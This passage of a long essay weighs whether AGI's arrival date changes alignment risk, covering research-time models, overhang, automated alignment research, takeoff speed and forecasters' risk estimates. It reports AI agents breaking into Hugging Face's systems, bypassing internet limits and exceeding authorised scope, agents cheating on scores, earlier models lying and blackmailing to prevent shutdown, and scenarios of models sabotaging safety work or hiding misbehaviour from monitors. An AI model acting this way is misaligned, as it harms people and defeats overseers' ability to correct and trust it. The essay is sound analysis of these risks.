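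The smooth version of the model is consistent with this for most people, since it gives only a 17% chance of finishing within two years. But an optimist who thinks present methods are already nearly sufficient has no reason to be alarmed by a two-year deadline. The commenter offered no evidence about what such optimists would say. The commenter's own pessimism also had little to do with technical difficulty. They expected people to "fumble the ball" even if the technical part turned out surprisingly easy, and a deadline might worry them because institutions react slowly.

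### Whether early years count for much

In 2022, an alignment researcher argued that timelines hardly matter when choosing what to work on. The researcher estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best alignment idea available at any given moment would take about 18 months, and probably much less. So unless AGI is closer than that, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, whether they have 10 years or 100. Training new researchers takes longer, so the cutoff for recruitment is about five years.

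The argument is about what researchers should do today. It doesn't show that only the last 18 months matter, though it is sometimes read that way. Its author accepted that the difference between 10, 30 and 100 years might matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival. Someone can be much more worried about AGI in 10 years than in 100 and still do the same work in both cases.

A fixed period for putting ideas into practice reduces the chance of success more when timelines are short. Suppose that, in the original example, putting the research into practice takes another 18 months. With 3 years left, only 18 months remain for research, which is too short for even the two-year job, so the chance of success falls from 30% to zero. With 15 years left, the chance is still 70%. One reply to the 2022 argument was that reducing this delay should be a priority if AGI is near. Another was that timelines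 should influence the choice of research, because some ideas are only worth developing if there is enough time to finish them.

A more serious challenge to the case for time is that early research may not be worth much, because researchers may be able to learn how to align AGI only by experimenting on systems that resemble it. Ngo's opponent asked him to imagine a worldwide ban on AI experiments, lasting as many decades as theorists needed to agree on a safe plan. Ngo said he would oppose the ban because he doubted that the world could solve alignment without experiments. He compared it to asking medieval theologians to work out the correct theory of physics without testing anything. His opponent thought that theorists could probably manage with the results of past experiments, although it would take them longer.

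If Ngo is right, the twelve extra years in the original example might not improve the chance of success. Suppose each of the last two years before AGI is worth five earlier years, because researchers then have systems close to AGI to study. Three years would contain the equivalent of 11 early years of research, and fifteen years would contain the equivalent of 23. Both are enough to finish the ten-year job but not the forty-year one, so the chance of success is 70% in either case.

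A delay could still be very valuable if it came late. In the three-year case, six more years with systems close to AGI would be worth another 30 early years, bringing the total to 41, enough for even the forty-year job. So if research on advanced systems is worth more, the best time for a pause is shortly before AGI, when researchers have such systems to work with. The argument is not a reason to want AGI itself sooner.

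A halt to the development of more powerful systems, unlike a ban on all experiments, would let researchers keep testing existing models. How much they would learn depends on how closely those models resemble AGI, which is hard to know in advance.

### Whether delay could make things worse

A delay can also be dangerous because it could create a hardware overhang, in which chips become cheaper and more plentiful while something holds back the AI systems that could use them. McAleese fears this would put superintelligence within reach of more groups. Capabilities may also jump when the obstacle disappears.

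OpenAI made a similar argument for short timelines in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023). It divided possible futures by whether AGI would come soon or late and whether takeoff would be slow or fast. Many people at the company thought the "safest quadrant" was short timelines with a slow takeoff. They thought that if AGI came sooner, developers would find it easier to coordinate, and takeoff would probably be slower because less spare computing power would have accumulated. A slow takeoff would then give people more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe.

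The argument for early AGI depends on a slow takeoff following it, so the main advantage disappears if early AGI leads to superintelligence within months. The same argument is also a reason not to build chips and data centres as fast as possible, since these add to the computing power that a new method could use. A company that wanted to avoid such an overhang could advocate limits on hardware instead of faster progress in AI.

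OpenAI associated early AGI with a slow takeoff, while Forethought associates it with a fast one. They could both be right about different causes of delay. If AGI is late because AI research is hard, progress after AGI is likely to be slow too. If it is late because governments halted the training of new models while factories kept making chips, capabilities could jump suddenly once training resumed. A treaty that also limited chip production would prevent most of that jump.

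OpenAI's actions in 2026 show more concern for gaining time. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would stop nearly all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model that hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

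That month, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

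This is more a change of emphasis than a clear reversal. *Planning for AGI and beyond* had suggested that leading developers might eventually need to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. The pauses don't test the overhang argument, because very little spare hardware can accumulate in a few weeks. They fit better with the view that time is most valuable late in AI development, since OpenAI paused after seeing what its advanced systems did and used the time to strengthen its safeguards.

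Delay might also do harm by giving more developers time to catch up. One of the two people who made estimates for Forethought's note put the chance that the United States beats China to AGI at 95% if companies fully automate AI research by 2027, 80% for 2035 and 50% for 2045. Forethought also expects people concerned about safety to have less influence if AGI comes late. Many of them now work at or with the leading companies, and would find it harder to reach the people in charge of a government project or one in China.

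The research-time model assumes that whoever builds AGI will use any known alignment solution. Suppose instead that each developer has an independent 90% chance of applying a known solution properly, and that a single failure is enough for catastrophe. The chance that all of them succeed is 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. A delay could therefore improve the odds of finding a solution, but if it also lets more developers build AGI, it could make it less likely that all of them use the solution properly. However, the extra time might let governments agree on rules that every developer has to follow.

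### Can AI labour replace calendar time?

If AI systems could do alignment research well, a few months of their work might replace years of human effort, and short timelines would be much less worrying. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that this possibility is a reason to start research that would take people decades to finish. Future AI systems can use even an incomplete research agenda as a guide to what to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which problems to solve. The argument applies especially to theoretical work on how rational agents make decisions, which has few immediate uses.

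Commenters on the post mostly doubted how much of this work would carry over to AI systems. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful, mainly because researchers could spend the same time making existing systems safer. If an agenda is mistaken, handing it to AI systems could also entrench the mistake. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that the leaders of AI companies would have to want their systems to pursue the agenda. John Wentworth replied that outside researchers could do the work themselves as long as at least one leading company kept selling access to its models. Lucas Teixeira objected that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could automate it.

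Teixeira's more fundamental point was that alignment research has to speed up relative to the development of more powerful AI. Suppose AGI is 3 years away in the original example, and AI makes alignment research ten times faster in the last year. Researchers then get 12 years' worth of work done, which is enough to finish the ten-year job, and the chance of success rises from 30% to 70%. But if AI also makes capabilities research ten times faster, the last year shrinks to about five weeks. Researchers then get only 3 years' worth of work done, the same as without AI help, and the chance stays at 30%. To finish the ten-year job, AI would have to speed up alignment research at least eight times as much as it speeds up capabilities research.

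The best evidence of what AI can already do comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known problems to work on, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received its scores on several safety tests. It could then see what the other agents had tried and begin again.

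The agents made progress on all ten problems. In each case, their top-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They measured success by how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method closed. In one set of runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 29% of that gap.

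Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of work on AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The comparison favoured the agents. The humans had to submit their ideas without testing or improving them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. The result shows that agents can search through many possible fixes cheaply, but not that they have better judgement than an experienced researcher who can also run experiments.

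The study gives mixed support to Nesov's idea that human research can usefully direct AI. Over 30 runs, agents that began with a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But both groups had read the same survey of existing research, most of which people presumably wrote. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from the sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the accumulated literature helps the agents, rather than a particular suggestion about where to start.

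A smaller experiment came closer to what developers would need to do. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the resulting model scored 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that an AI system can do much of the routine work of aligning a somewhat stronger successor, at least for the ten problems the study measured. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

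Researchers already knew how to test for all of these problems. Chen and colleagues warn that more dangerous failures may be rare, unknown, or visible only when an AI works on a task for several days. An agent that needs days to test one idea can't try hundreds in a week. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. If so, automation could leave alignment further behind than before.

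They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. None of the methods they reported came from an attempt they had identified as cheating. But a future system that tried harder to hide its cheating might be much more difficult to catch.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could produce convincing but wrong evidence that an AI is safe, even if the AI doing the research doesn't intend to deceive anyone. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding whether good results on honesty tests mean that a much more powerful system will be safe, or how much confidence to draw from twenty studies that all share the same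 assumption.

Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI to be harder to find. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people overlook. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that their work is correct. In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose an error, but an error in alignment research might not be discovered until developers release a dangerous system.

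The research-time model assumes that developers know when the alignment work is finished. If automated research leads them to believe wrongly that it is, they may release AGI earlier than they otherwise would have, in which case faster research will have made things worse.

How much time AI labour can save therefore depends on how much of the work people can check easily. Suppose AGI is three years away and alignment would take ten years without AI. Suppose also that AI makes the easily checked part ten times faster, while the rest continues at the present pace. If 80% of the work is easy to check, the whole job takes 2.8 years and is finished just before AGI arrives. If only half is easy to check, the job takes 5.5 years, which is too long. Using more agents wouldn't fix this, because the half that is hard to check takes five years by itself.

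## Would AGI that arrives soon be a kind that is easier to align?

AGI that arrives soon would probably be a scaled-up version of today's language models, and developers have had more success in aligning those than many researchers expected. This gives someone who is unsure how AGI will come about a reason to worry less about an early arrival. The reason is much weaker for superintelligence, because developers have so far succeeded with models whose work people can still read and check.

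The argument treats the date only as a clue to what kind of AI has arrived, and it has three steps:

1. If AGI arrives within a few years, it will probably be a language model that developers reached by extending present methods.
2. Such models learn from human writing, and developers can inspect, test and retrain them.
3. These features make them easier to align than AGI that uses some method nobody has found yet.

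How much the date matters depends on how unsure a person is about the method. Suppose three people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 15% if AGI is a language model and 50% if it comes from a new method. They disagree only about whether language models will become AGI:

| Belief about language models | Chance that AGI in 2030 is one | Risk if AGI comes in 2030 | Chance that AGI in 2045 is one | Risk if AGI comes in 2045 |
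|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain they will become AGI | 100% | 15% | 100% | 15% |
| Unsure | 90% | 18.5% | 30% | 39.5% |
| Certain they never will | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Only the unsure person learns anything from the date AGI arrives. A late arrival suggests to them that language models weren't enough, so their risk estimate is 21 points higher for AGI in 2045 than for AGI in 2030. This difference could outweigh the benefit of fifteen more years of research. At McAleese's guess of one point a year, the research would remove 15 points, leaving their estimate for 2045 six points higher.

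Each of the other two people would give the same risk for either date, but their answers could still produce a correlation between short timelines and optimism in a survey, because they disagree about one technical question. The one who trusts language models has a reason to expect AGI soon and puts the risk at 15%. The one who doesn't will probably expect AGI later and puts the risk at 50%.

Some people do reason from the date in this way. In the comments on Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025), one person discussed monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. They expected this to stop being useful eventually, because models would reason illegibly or not in text at all. But they held this view partly because their timelines were long, and said they would be "quite bullish" on the technique if AGI were as close as people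 at Anthropic think. Another commenter, in a separate discussion, had grown more pessimistic over a year largely because they had come to expect AGI later, after some less readable design had replaced today's models. (The reply was that such designs might be easier to inspect than current ones, though worse in other ways.)

### Would early AGI be a language model?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the leading companies won't risk a new method while scaling up language models continues to bring results. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, an overview from March 2026, describes capabilities as still improving exponentially, and says progress may have sped up recently as AI begins to help develop AI. If AGI came in 2028, there would also have been little time to invent a new method and scale it up.

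But Alexander thinks a replacement could come quickly. If scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try alternatives they already know about, before progress resumes where it stopped. If he is right, AGI arriving soon would be weaker evidence that it is a language model.

In a 2025 discussion of the question, one commenter gave about a 65% chance that, if AGI comes before 2035, it will come more or less from scaling up language models, including those with a lot of extra training on practical tasks. A second commenter preferred to draw the line at 2030 or 2032, because growth in computing power must slow around then and easily available training data will run short. If language models have not fully automated AI research by that point, this commenter would take it as strong evidence that AGI needs a new method.

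The first commenter gave only about a 30% chance that superintelligence would come from scaling language models, and was even less sure of that number. The gap between the two estimates matters for alignment because the first AGI could be a well-behaved language model that then helps invent a different kind of AI, which nobody knows how to align.

### What models get from human text

Before language models, many researchers expected advanced AI to learn mainly by trial and error in simulated worlds. *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. It was unclear how anyone would teach human values to such a system. A language model absorbs a good deal about human values during pretraining, when it learns to predict vast amounts of human writing.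 Developers can then tell it to be helpful and harmless, and it will already have learned what those words mean.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made an early version of the optimists' case in 2023. They pointed out that developers have advantages over parents and teachers, because developers can look inside a neural network, choose everything it learns from and decide exactly what to reward. Each generation of controllable AI could also help control the next, so Pope and Belrose expected even superhuman AI to remain more controllable than people.

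Pope was replying in part to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent pessimists. Yudkowsky argued that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans came to want other things and invented contraception. He concluded by analogy that training an AI towards a goal wouldn't make it want that goal. Pope answered that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't reward them for caring about it. A language model does have a concept of human values, he argued, so training could reward it for caring about them.

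Critics asked at the time whether the two optimists meant AI roughly as capable as people or far more capable. One critic was also very optimistic about staying safe with AI roughly as capable as people, but worried that more capable models would learn to satisfy the people rating them instead of doing what those people wanted. A model benefits from fooling its raters only once it is good at it, so the problem could appear quite suddenly as models improve.

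Pretraining has since turned out to be about as safe as the optimists hoped. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, now puts the chance that pretraining alone will create a coherent misaligned model at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. He argued in early 2023 that a system trained only to predict text should become a predictor with no goals of its own, and he thinks experience has mostly supported this.

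After pretraining, however, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and they would probably expand this stage the most on the way to AGI. In *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of brain-like AI, argues that a model can't keep gaining new knowledge indefinitely without some measure of success to learn from. As it learns more from that measure, he expects the niceness it got from human text to be diluted and replaced by ruthless pursuit of a high score.

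If so, a language model in 2030 might have less in common with today's models than its name suggests. But Byrnes also says developers could slow the dilution by limiting the amount of reinforcement learning, following it with more training on the judgements of careful experts, or fixing faulty exercises that accidentally reward cheating. He has no strong opinion on whether such measures would be enough, and is unsure whether language models will become badly misaligned.

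### How well current models behave

The optimists' best evidence comes from 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and alignment improved anyway. The early signs were bad. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests and that OpenAI's o3 often lied. Most of these models would also blackmail people to prevent their shutdown. Leike was worried enough to write an internal memo, which he says "didn't age well".

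Anthropic's main measure of alignment is an automated audit. One AI agent receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and tries to provoke the model into misbehaving. A separate model judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was far better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Anthropic also added some fairly simple training data aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour. Such behaviour fell to almost zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

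A model might do well in an audit only because it recognises the test. Anthropic checked for this by examining its models' internals, and it removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much better at spotting tests. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, so Leike thinks test awareness accounts for a fairly small part of the improvement, though he can't vouch for other companies' models.

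These results are encouraging, but they come from a company auditing its own products with a method that Leike himself calls very imperfect. He also says that because models are easy to steer, it would be easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. The results are good evidence that developers can remove a fault they have noticed, but weaker evidence that few serious faults remain.

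Some researchers have become much more optimistic about alignment. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. He is optimistic about using weaker, aligned models to monitor stronger ones, particularly because current models are more aligned than he expected.

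*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* agrees that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but argues that alignment hasn't improved enough to match the higher stakes. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often on each task but people trust it with ten times as many tasks, the total number of failures rises fivefold. Each failure may also do more damage because the model has more access and skill.

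The events of summer 2026 fit this more pessimistic view. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved for exceeding its authorised scope, were both built with present methods, so AGI that arrives soon would not necessarily behave well. But OpenAI found the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before release and held the model back. Optimists expect developers to learn from failures in this way, which works as long as the failures are visible and survivable.

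### Will present methods work on models people can't check?

Hubinger thinks current models are "pretty well aligned" but still considers alignment hard, because developers have so far met only the easier parts of the problem. When people can read what a model did and see that it was wrong, they can correct it and try again. Once a model's work is too complicated or its mistakes too subtle for them to judge, they no longer know which behaviour to correct. Leike agrees that alignment is still "on easy mode". He also reports that Anthropic worked for much of 2025 on supervising difficult tasks that have no clear right answer, but didn't make much progress.

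Hubinger's greatest worry is training on long tasks in the real world, which developers had barely begun when he wrote. His example is Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a business over a long period. Training a model to do well at this would reward it for acquiring resources, gaining influence and protecting itself. A model that had learned to value these things might behave well only to avoid correction. Hubinger puts the chance of catastrophe from each of his scenarios below 50%, so he isn't predicting that present methods will fail.

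Garriga-Alonso replied that developers can fail many times and learn from it, as engineers do when a bridge collapses. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need enormous investment and progress has been very smooth. He also argues that an aligned model can monitor a slightly more capable successor, which can then monitor the next. He compares this to a proof by induction, with current models as the first case.

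He cites an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, managed to supervise a stronger model. Another commenter was unimpressed, arguing that people and current AI systems do better together because they have different strengths, and that this advantage would vanish once AI was better at everything. The commenter also suspected that training gets the model to imitate experts in the human text it learned from. That text contains no superhuman experts, so this may not work beyond human level.

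Hubinger accepts that using each model to align the next is the main hope, but he sees two dangers. The first is that if people let a misaligned model help design its successor, it could align the successor to its own goals, and so wouldn't need to take over the world itself. It could sabotage a safety experiment by reversing the sign of a result, perhaps without writing down any incriminating reasoning. The second is that capabilities are growing exponentially, he argues, so the gap between each model and the next will grow.

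The commenter who expected to be bullish on chain of thought challenged this last claim. The length of task that AI can complete has grown exponentially, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has risen roughly linearly, so whether the gap between successive models is growing depends on the measure. The induction requires each model to reliably oversee the next, and neither measure shows whether it can. The commenter still expected progress to speed up during an intelligence explosion. Leike warns that AI has begun to automate AI research, which could leave little time to align superintelligence.

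AGI that arrived by 2028 would probably be a familiar kind of model, but Ord suspects it might have arrived so soon because AI was rapidly improving itself. An early date is least reassuring in that case, because developers would have to rely on each model to check the next and would have less opportunity to confirm that the checks worked.

### Byrnes's later, more dangerous paradigm

Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), doesn't think language models will ever reach superintelligence, whatever training or software people add to them. He expects it to come from a different learning algorithm, more like the one in the human brain, and guesses that this will take "probably 5–25 years". As evidence that such an algorithm exists, he cites the human cortex, which has a fairly uniform structure yet lets people learn farming, computing and rocket design, none of which evolution prepared them for.

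Byrnes expects the new method to need very few resources. He thinks one consumer graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AGI. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in *AI 2027*. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build such an AGI, and people would have almost no time to study weaker versions.

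Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that this kind of AI will scheme against people and care nothing for them unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough. He thinks AI can pick up kindness by imitating people, as language models do, but AI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or planning will pursue its objective ruthlessly. An objective of being helpful, for example, would turn into one of appearing helpful. Humans are an exception because many sets of innate rewards arose during evolution, and some that supported kindness survived. Repeating that search with large AI systems would be extremely expensive.

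So Byrnes can accept most of the good news about current models and remain very pessimistic. He grants that existing techniques may well be good enough for language models, but thinks this is largely irrelevant to superintelligence. An early date wouldn't reassure him either, because he expects superintelligence to use the new method no matter when it arrives, like the person in the bottom row of the table. Other things being equal, he would still prefer AGI to come later, because he thinks alignment needs much more work.

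Byrnes's short explanation for disagreeing with most alignment researchers is that they expect language models to scale to superintelligence and he doesn't. One commenter replied that this expectation wasn't very important to their own view. They didn't feel strongly that language models would scale that far, but still expected a much slower takeoff than Byrnes did, probably lasting between six months and a few years.

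A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* replied that a new paradigm would first appear in a weaker form. Developers might combine it with language models, so that it joined the existing trend more or less smoothly. It would still take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the range of human ability, probably on a massive amount of computing hardware. The commenter gave only about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI.

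The commenter also counted the huge investment in AI as evidence against Byrnes, because a theory of gradual progress predicts such investment and a theory of sudden takeoff does not. They judged that this evidence favors gradual progress by about two to one, which would lower a 50% estimate of the chance of sudden takeoff to 33%, but a 95% estimate only to about 90%. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this size are rare, but replies that some inventions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, could have come many years earlier.

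If the commenter is right, AGI from a new paradigm would also give developers weaker versions to learn from, and a late date would be less alarming. Pope went further in 2023, expecting new capabilities to work with existing alignment techniques after some ordinary engineering, as earlier ones usually had. In the example with the table, this would bring the 50% risk closer to 15%. If the two risks were equal, we could learn nothing useful about alignment from the date.

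### Takeoff speed as a shared cause

The dispute with Byrnes is largely about takeoff speed, which can shape both a person's timeline and their view of alignment. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slow takeoff was likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expected someone to build a slightly worse version of AGI first, which would already transform the world.

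Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% that is normal now. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. No such doubling has happened yet, so this test has not settled the disagreement.

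"Slow" is a confusing word for this view, because Christiano's point is that AI will have a larger effect on the world sooner. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this, Yudkowsky called the claim about "sooner" misleading. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big effects to come later, measured from today, even if they come earlier relative to superintelligence. The date of superintelligence isn't fixed, because it depends on the same facts about AI that determine how fast takeoff is.

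Daniel Kokotajlo answers that slow takeoff causes shorter timelines but is correlated with longer ones. It causes shorter timelines because AI speeds up research before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI needs ten years of research at today's pace. If AI is no help until the very end, AGI arrives in ten years. If AI doubles the pace from the halfway point, the second half takes two and a half years, and AGI arrives in seven and a half.

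If AGI instead needs twenty years of research, with the same help starting at the halfway point, it arrives in fifteen years, and the period between useful AI and AGI lasts five years instead of two and a half. Forethought also links a late AGI to a slow takeoff. Because nobody knows how hard AGI is to build, its early arrival would be evidence that it was easy to build and that progress beyond it would be fast.

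Kokotajlo thinks the second effect is stronger, and believes Christiano would agree. He recalls Christiano saying roughly that if AGI came by 2030, takeoff would obviously be very fast. Since Kokotajlo also thinks that short timelines and fast takeoff each make catastrophe more likely, he was surprised that people's views on timelines, takeoff speed and the risk of catastrophe weren't more closely correlated.

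An early date for AGI suggests that it will be built with today's methods, which is a reason for optimism about alignment, but it also suggests a fast takeoff, which is a reason for pessimism. A person could reasonably give more weight to either. Someone who expects superintelligence to come years after AGI, whatever the date, should care more about the kind of AI, while someone who expects it within months should care more about the speed.

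Takeoff speed affects how much developers can learn before mistakes become fatal. Buck Shlegeris, in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), notes that in a slow takeoff, many aspects of the alignment problem will already have appeared in weaker, less dangerous systems. In a fast takeoff, the risk never looks much more obvious than it does today, so people who already worry about extinction will do most of the research. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that using each generation of AI to align the next is easier without sudden jumps in capability.

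Yudkowsky doubts that gradual progress would give such useful warnings. A model that can hide 95% of what it is doing can predict that people would catch it, so it would do nothing wrong. A slightly better model that can hide everything would have no reason to hold back. Its behaviour would change completely after only a small improvement in ability, and its developers may have mistaken the earlier restraint for good alignment. The misbehaviour researchers have found so far has been easy to spot, which Hubinger also regards as a reason not to take too much comfort from having fixed it.

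Some people think the difficulty of alignment is unrelated to takeoff speed or timing. In one online exchange, one of them pointed out that AI might soon do almost all human work and then stall for years, until someone found a new approach that could lead to superintelligence either slowly or quickly. We would then learn little from the date of the first milestone about how hard the later system was to align.

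His opponent thought that beliefs about difficulty and speed tend to share a source. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky expect AI to acquire general intelligence suddenly, and they expect the methods that had controlled it to fail at the same moment. They support both claims with the example of human evolution, in which abilities increased dramatically and people stopped serving the ends that evolution had selected them for. Someone who expects gradual progress has less reason to believe that alignment techniques will suddenly stop working.

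The opponent conceded that the connection isn't strict. A person could expect a sudden jump in capabilities and still trust present methods if the AI available before the jump could do most of the necessary alignment research. Someone could also expect a slow takeoff and still think alignment will fail because developers will ignore the warnings or remove only the misbehaviour they can see.

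## How much does a forecaster's risk estimate change with the arrival date?

Most people who have estimated the risk of catastrophe for several AGI arrival dates think the risk is lower if AGI comes later, but they disagree about how much lower. The forecaster Eli Lifland's estimate is 20 percentage points lower for the latest date than for the earliest. In a poll he ran, the typical respondent's estimate was about 50 points lower. Different people's estimates for the same date vary by even more, so timelines can explain only part of the disagreement about p(doom).

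### Lifland's forecast

Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published the most fully explained forecast of this kind. In September 2022, Eli Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, gave a rough chance that AGI would arrive in each of five periods, and the chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe if it did. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives his overall risk:

| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk if it arrives then | Adds to the total |
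|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 points |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80 points |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40 points |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50 points |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10 points |
| Total | 100% | | 50.45% |

He started with an overall risk of about 50% and then translated his intuitions "very roughly" into figures for each period, so the total from those figures is a check on his consistency and not an independent estimate.

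Lifland thought there were three main ways to avoid a catastrophe, and that AGI's arrival date mattered differently for each. He gave a 10% chance that alignment would turn out fairly easy and common-sense precautions would be enough, in which case timelines would hardly matter. He gave another 20% chance that developers would solve alignment through hard technical work, without much help from governments but probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems in aligning stronger ones. He expected extra time to help most in this second case, because the field could grow. But he wasn't sure, since a later AGI might leave researchers with less time to work on strong systems.

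The last 20% was for hard technical work combined with coordination to slow AI down, which would give researchers a long period with systems advanced enough to learn from but not yet able to cause a catastrophe. He wasn't sure whether a later date would make this more or less likely. By then the leading companies might not care about alignment at all, which would make coordination harder. But there would probably also be more warning shots, accidents that alarm people before AI can do irreversible damage. On balance he thought extra time would help slightly.

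These reasons explain why his curve is fairly flat. He put the risk from AGI arriving after 2060 at three quarters of the risk from AGI arriving between 2025 and 2030, so he expected most of the danger to remain even after several more decades of research.

Lifland's total is an average of his five risk estimates, weighted by how likely he thinks AGI is to arrive in each period, so changing the timeline can't move the total outside their range. Someone who shared his risk estimates but was certain that AGI would arrive before 2025 would have a total of 65%. Certainty about each later period would give 60%, 55%, 50% and 45%. The first period has passed, so the possible range is now 45% to 60%. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10% must therefore disagree with Lifland about how dangerous AGI would be on a given date, whatever they think about when it will arrive.

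This exercise assumes that people would keep the same risk curve if their timelines changed, which may not be true. One participant in the thread, who expected AGI very soon, said their overall risk would be below 50% if they had the timelines of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose median was then 2040. Yet when they supposed that AGI arrived in 2042, they gave a higher risk than they had expected to. They had to imagine some worlds where Cotra had been right all along, and others where a frightening accident in 2025 led to a fifteen-year ban that ended when North Korea built AGI. In the worlds with a ban, AI would have become cheaper to develop, the hardware overhang would be larger, and takeoff would be faster.

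If this person came to agree with Cotra, they would give little weight to the second kind of world, and their risk estimate for a 2042 arrival would fall. Reweighting their old curve would therefore understate how much a longer timeline would lower their overall risk estimate.

### McAleese's straight line

McAleese's model is steeper over the long run. The risk starts at 50% for superintelligence arriving in 2022 and falls by about one percentage point for each year of delay, to 45% after 5 years, 30% after 20 and 10% after 40. It keeps falling until the problem is solved, which he takes to mean a risk of around 1 in 1,000.

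McAleese chose 50% as the starting point. Toby Ord had estimated in *The Precipice* that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, after allowing for serious efforts to prevent one. McAleese thought the figure could be 90% or more with no alignment research. He chose a number between the two because researchers had done some work by 2022, but not much.

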